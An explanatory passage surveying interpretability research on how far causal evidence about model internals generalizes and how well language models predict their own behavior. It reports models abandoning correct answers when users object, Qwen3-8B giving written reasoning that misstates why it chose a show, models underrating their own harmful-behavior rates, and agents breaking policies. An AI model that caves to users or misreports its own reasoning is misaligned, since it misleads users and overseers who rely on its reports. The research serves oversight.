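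A researcher who finds a useful component in one model can therefore reasonably look for one with the same function in a related model, but shouldn't expect to find it in the same place. Skipping that search can backfire, as Li and colleagues' experiment with two copies of Olmo showed. Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon map every new model, so nobody will need to generalize from one model to another. Such tools would help people who have the weights, but users of closed models would still depend on what researchers learned from other models.

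### How far causal evidence reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about a model's internals generalize only as far as the causal evidence for them allows. They sort evidence by Judea Pearl's three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activity goes along with refusals | Researchers can predict refusals from this activity | The model uses this activity to refuse |
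| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals on prompts like those tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful request that succeeded, a different activity would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other requests |

The second row contains a common mistake. If changing a component changes the refusals, the component is enough to affect them, but another component may do the same job. If a developer disables the first one to remove an unwanted behavior, the behavior may continue.

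Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and concluded that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

Stronger causal evidence doesn't automatically widen a claim's scope, as the last row shows. Joshi and colleagues point to the theory of transport as a way to decide when a finding applies to new prompts. They hope researchers will eventually be able to use it to predict, before changing a model, which prompts the change will affect, but they present this as a question for research.

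Some researchers take the more practical view that a method is good enough if it succeeds on a well-chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. This reply is strong when the goal is to control a model, but predictions can sometimes succeed without causal evidence.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested whether attention heads could predict how small models would classify new strings of parentheses. The training data fit two rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the first. Models with certain attention heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so the heads predicted which rule a model had learned. In one version of the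 experiment, disabling the heads didn't change the model's behavior, so they were a reliable sign of the rule without being part of the mechanism that applied it. This result doesn't establish whether the heads would also predict the rule in models trained on other data. A causal explanation of why the heads occur with the rule would help answer that.

### How well models predict their own behavior

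The easiest explanation to get is the model's own, but it can be wrong, as CHIVE found with Qwen3-8B. A user asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

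Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such self-knowledge more systematically, with 12 model configurations from six developers and nine sets of behavioral tests. One set measures, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked models to predict their own rates and compared the predictions with the measured rates. They also made predictions from sources that contained no self-knowledge.

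| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction about itself, after it has seen the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
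| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' self-descriptions reflect how AI assistants typically behave and contain little information about the individual model's peculiarities. Frontier models were not significantly better at describing themselves, though the uncertainty allows for a small improvement. For harmful behaviors, models' estimates of their own rates averaged about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

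The bottom row suggests that a tester who can't measure a model should look at measurements of similar models. This works well when models share a behavior, such as finding the same subjects difficult. But on one test of whether agents break policies they should follow, where the models differed greatly, the correlation was −0.09. Measurements of other models are therefore least useful for quirks specific to one model, and self-reports were little better there.

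Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behavior, at least for specific changes to a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of prompt edits from CHIVE whose effects had been measured. After responding, each model had to say whether a certain edit would have changed its behavior. Both models became much better at this on new cases, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

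The improvement carried over to a kind of test that was not in the training data. In this test, the prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and the model had to say whether its verdict would have been different without the hint. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still recognized only 11% of those where the opinion had changed its verdict.

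Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, with less success. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior they had been trained on, but the gains didn't transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behavior, so a model could end up accurately describing how it used to behave. Karvonen and colleagues found that penalizing changes to ordinary responses can nearly prevent this drift, though it didn't make the predictions more accurate. The two teams also asked for different predictions, and predicting the effect of one edit on a visible response is probably easier than estimating a rate across many situations.

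Training models to explain their behavior freely, without a yes-or-no question, worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Even the successful training doesn't seem to have given the models access to their own mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models' knowledge came from the measured edits, so a developer could train a separate model on the same data to make the predictions and leave the original unchanged.
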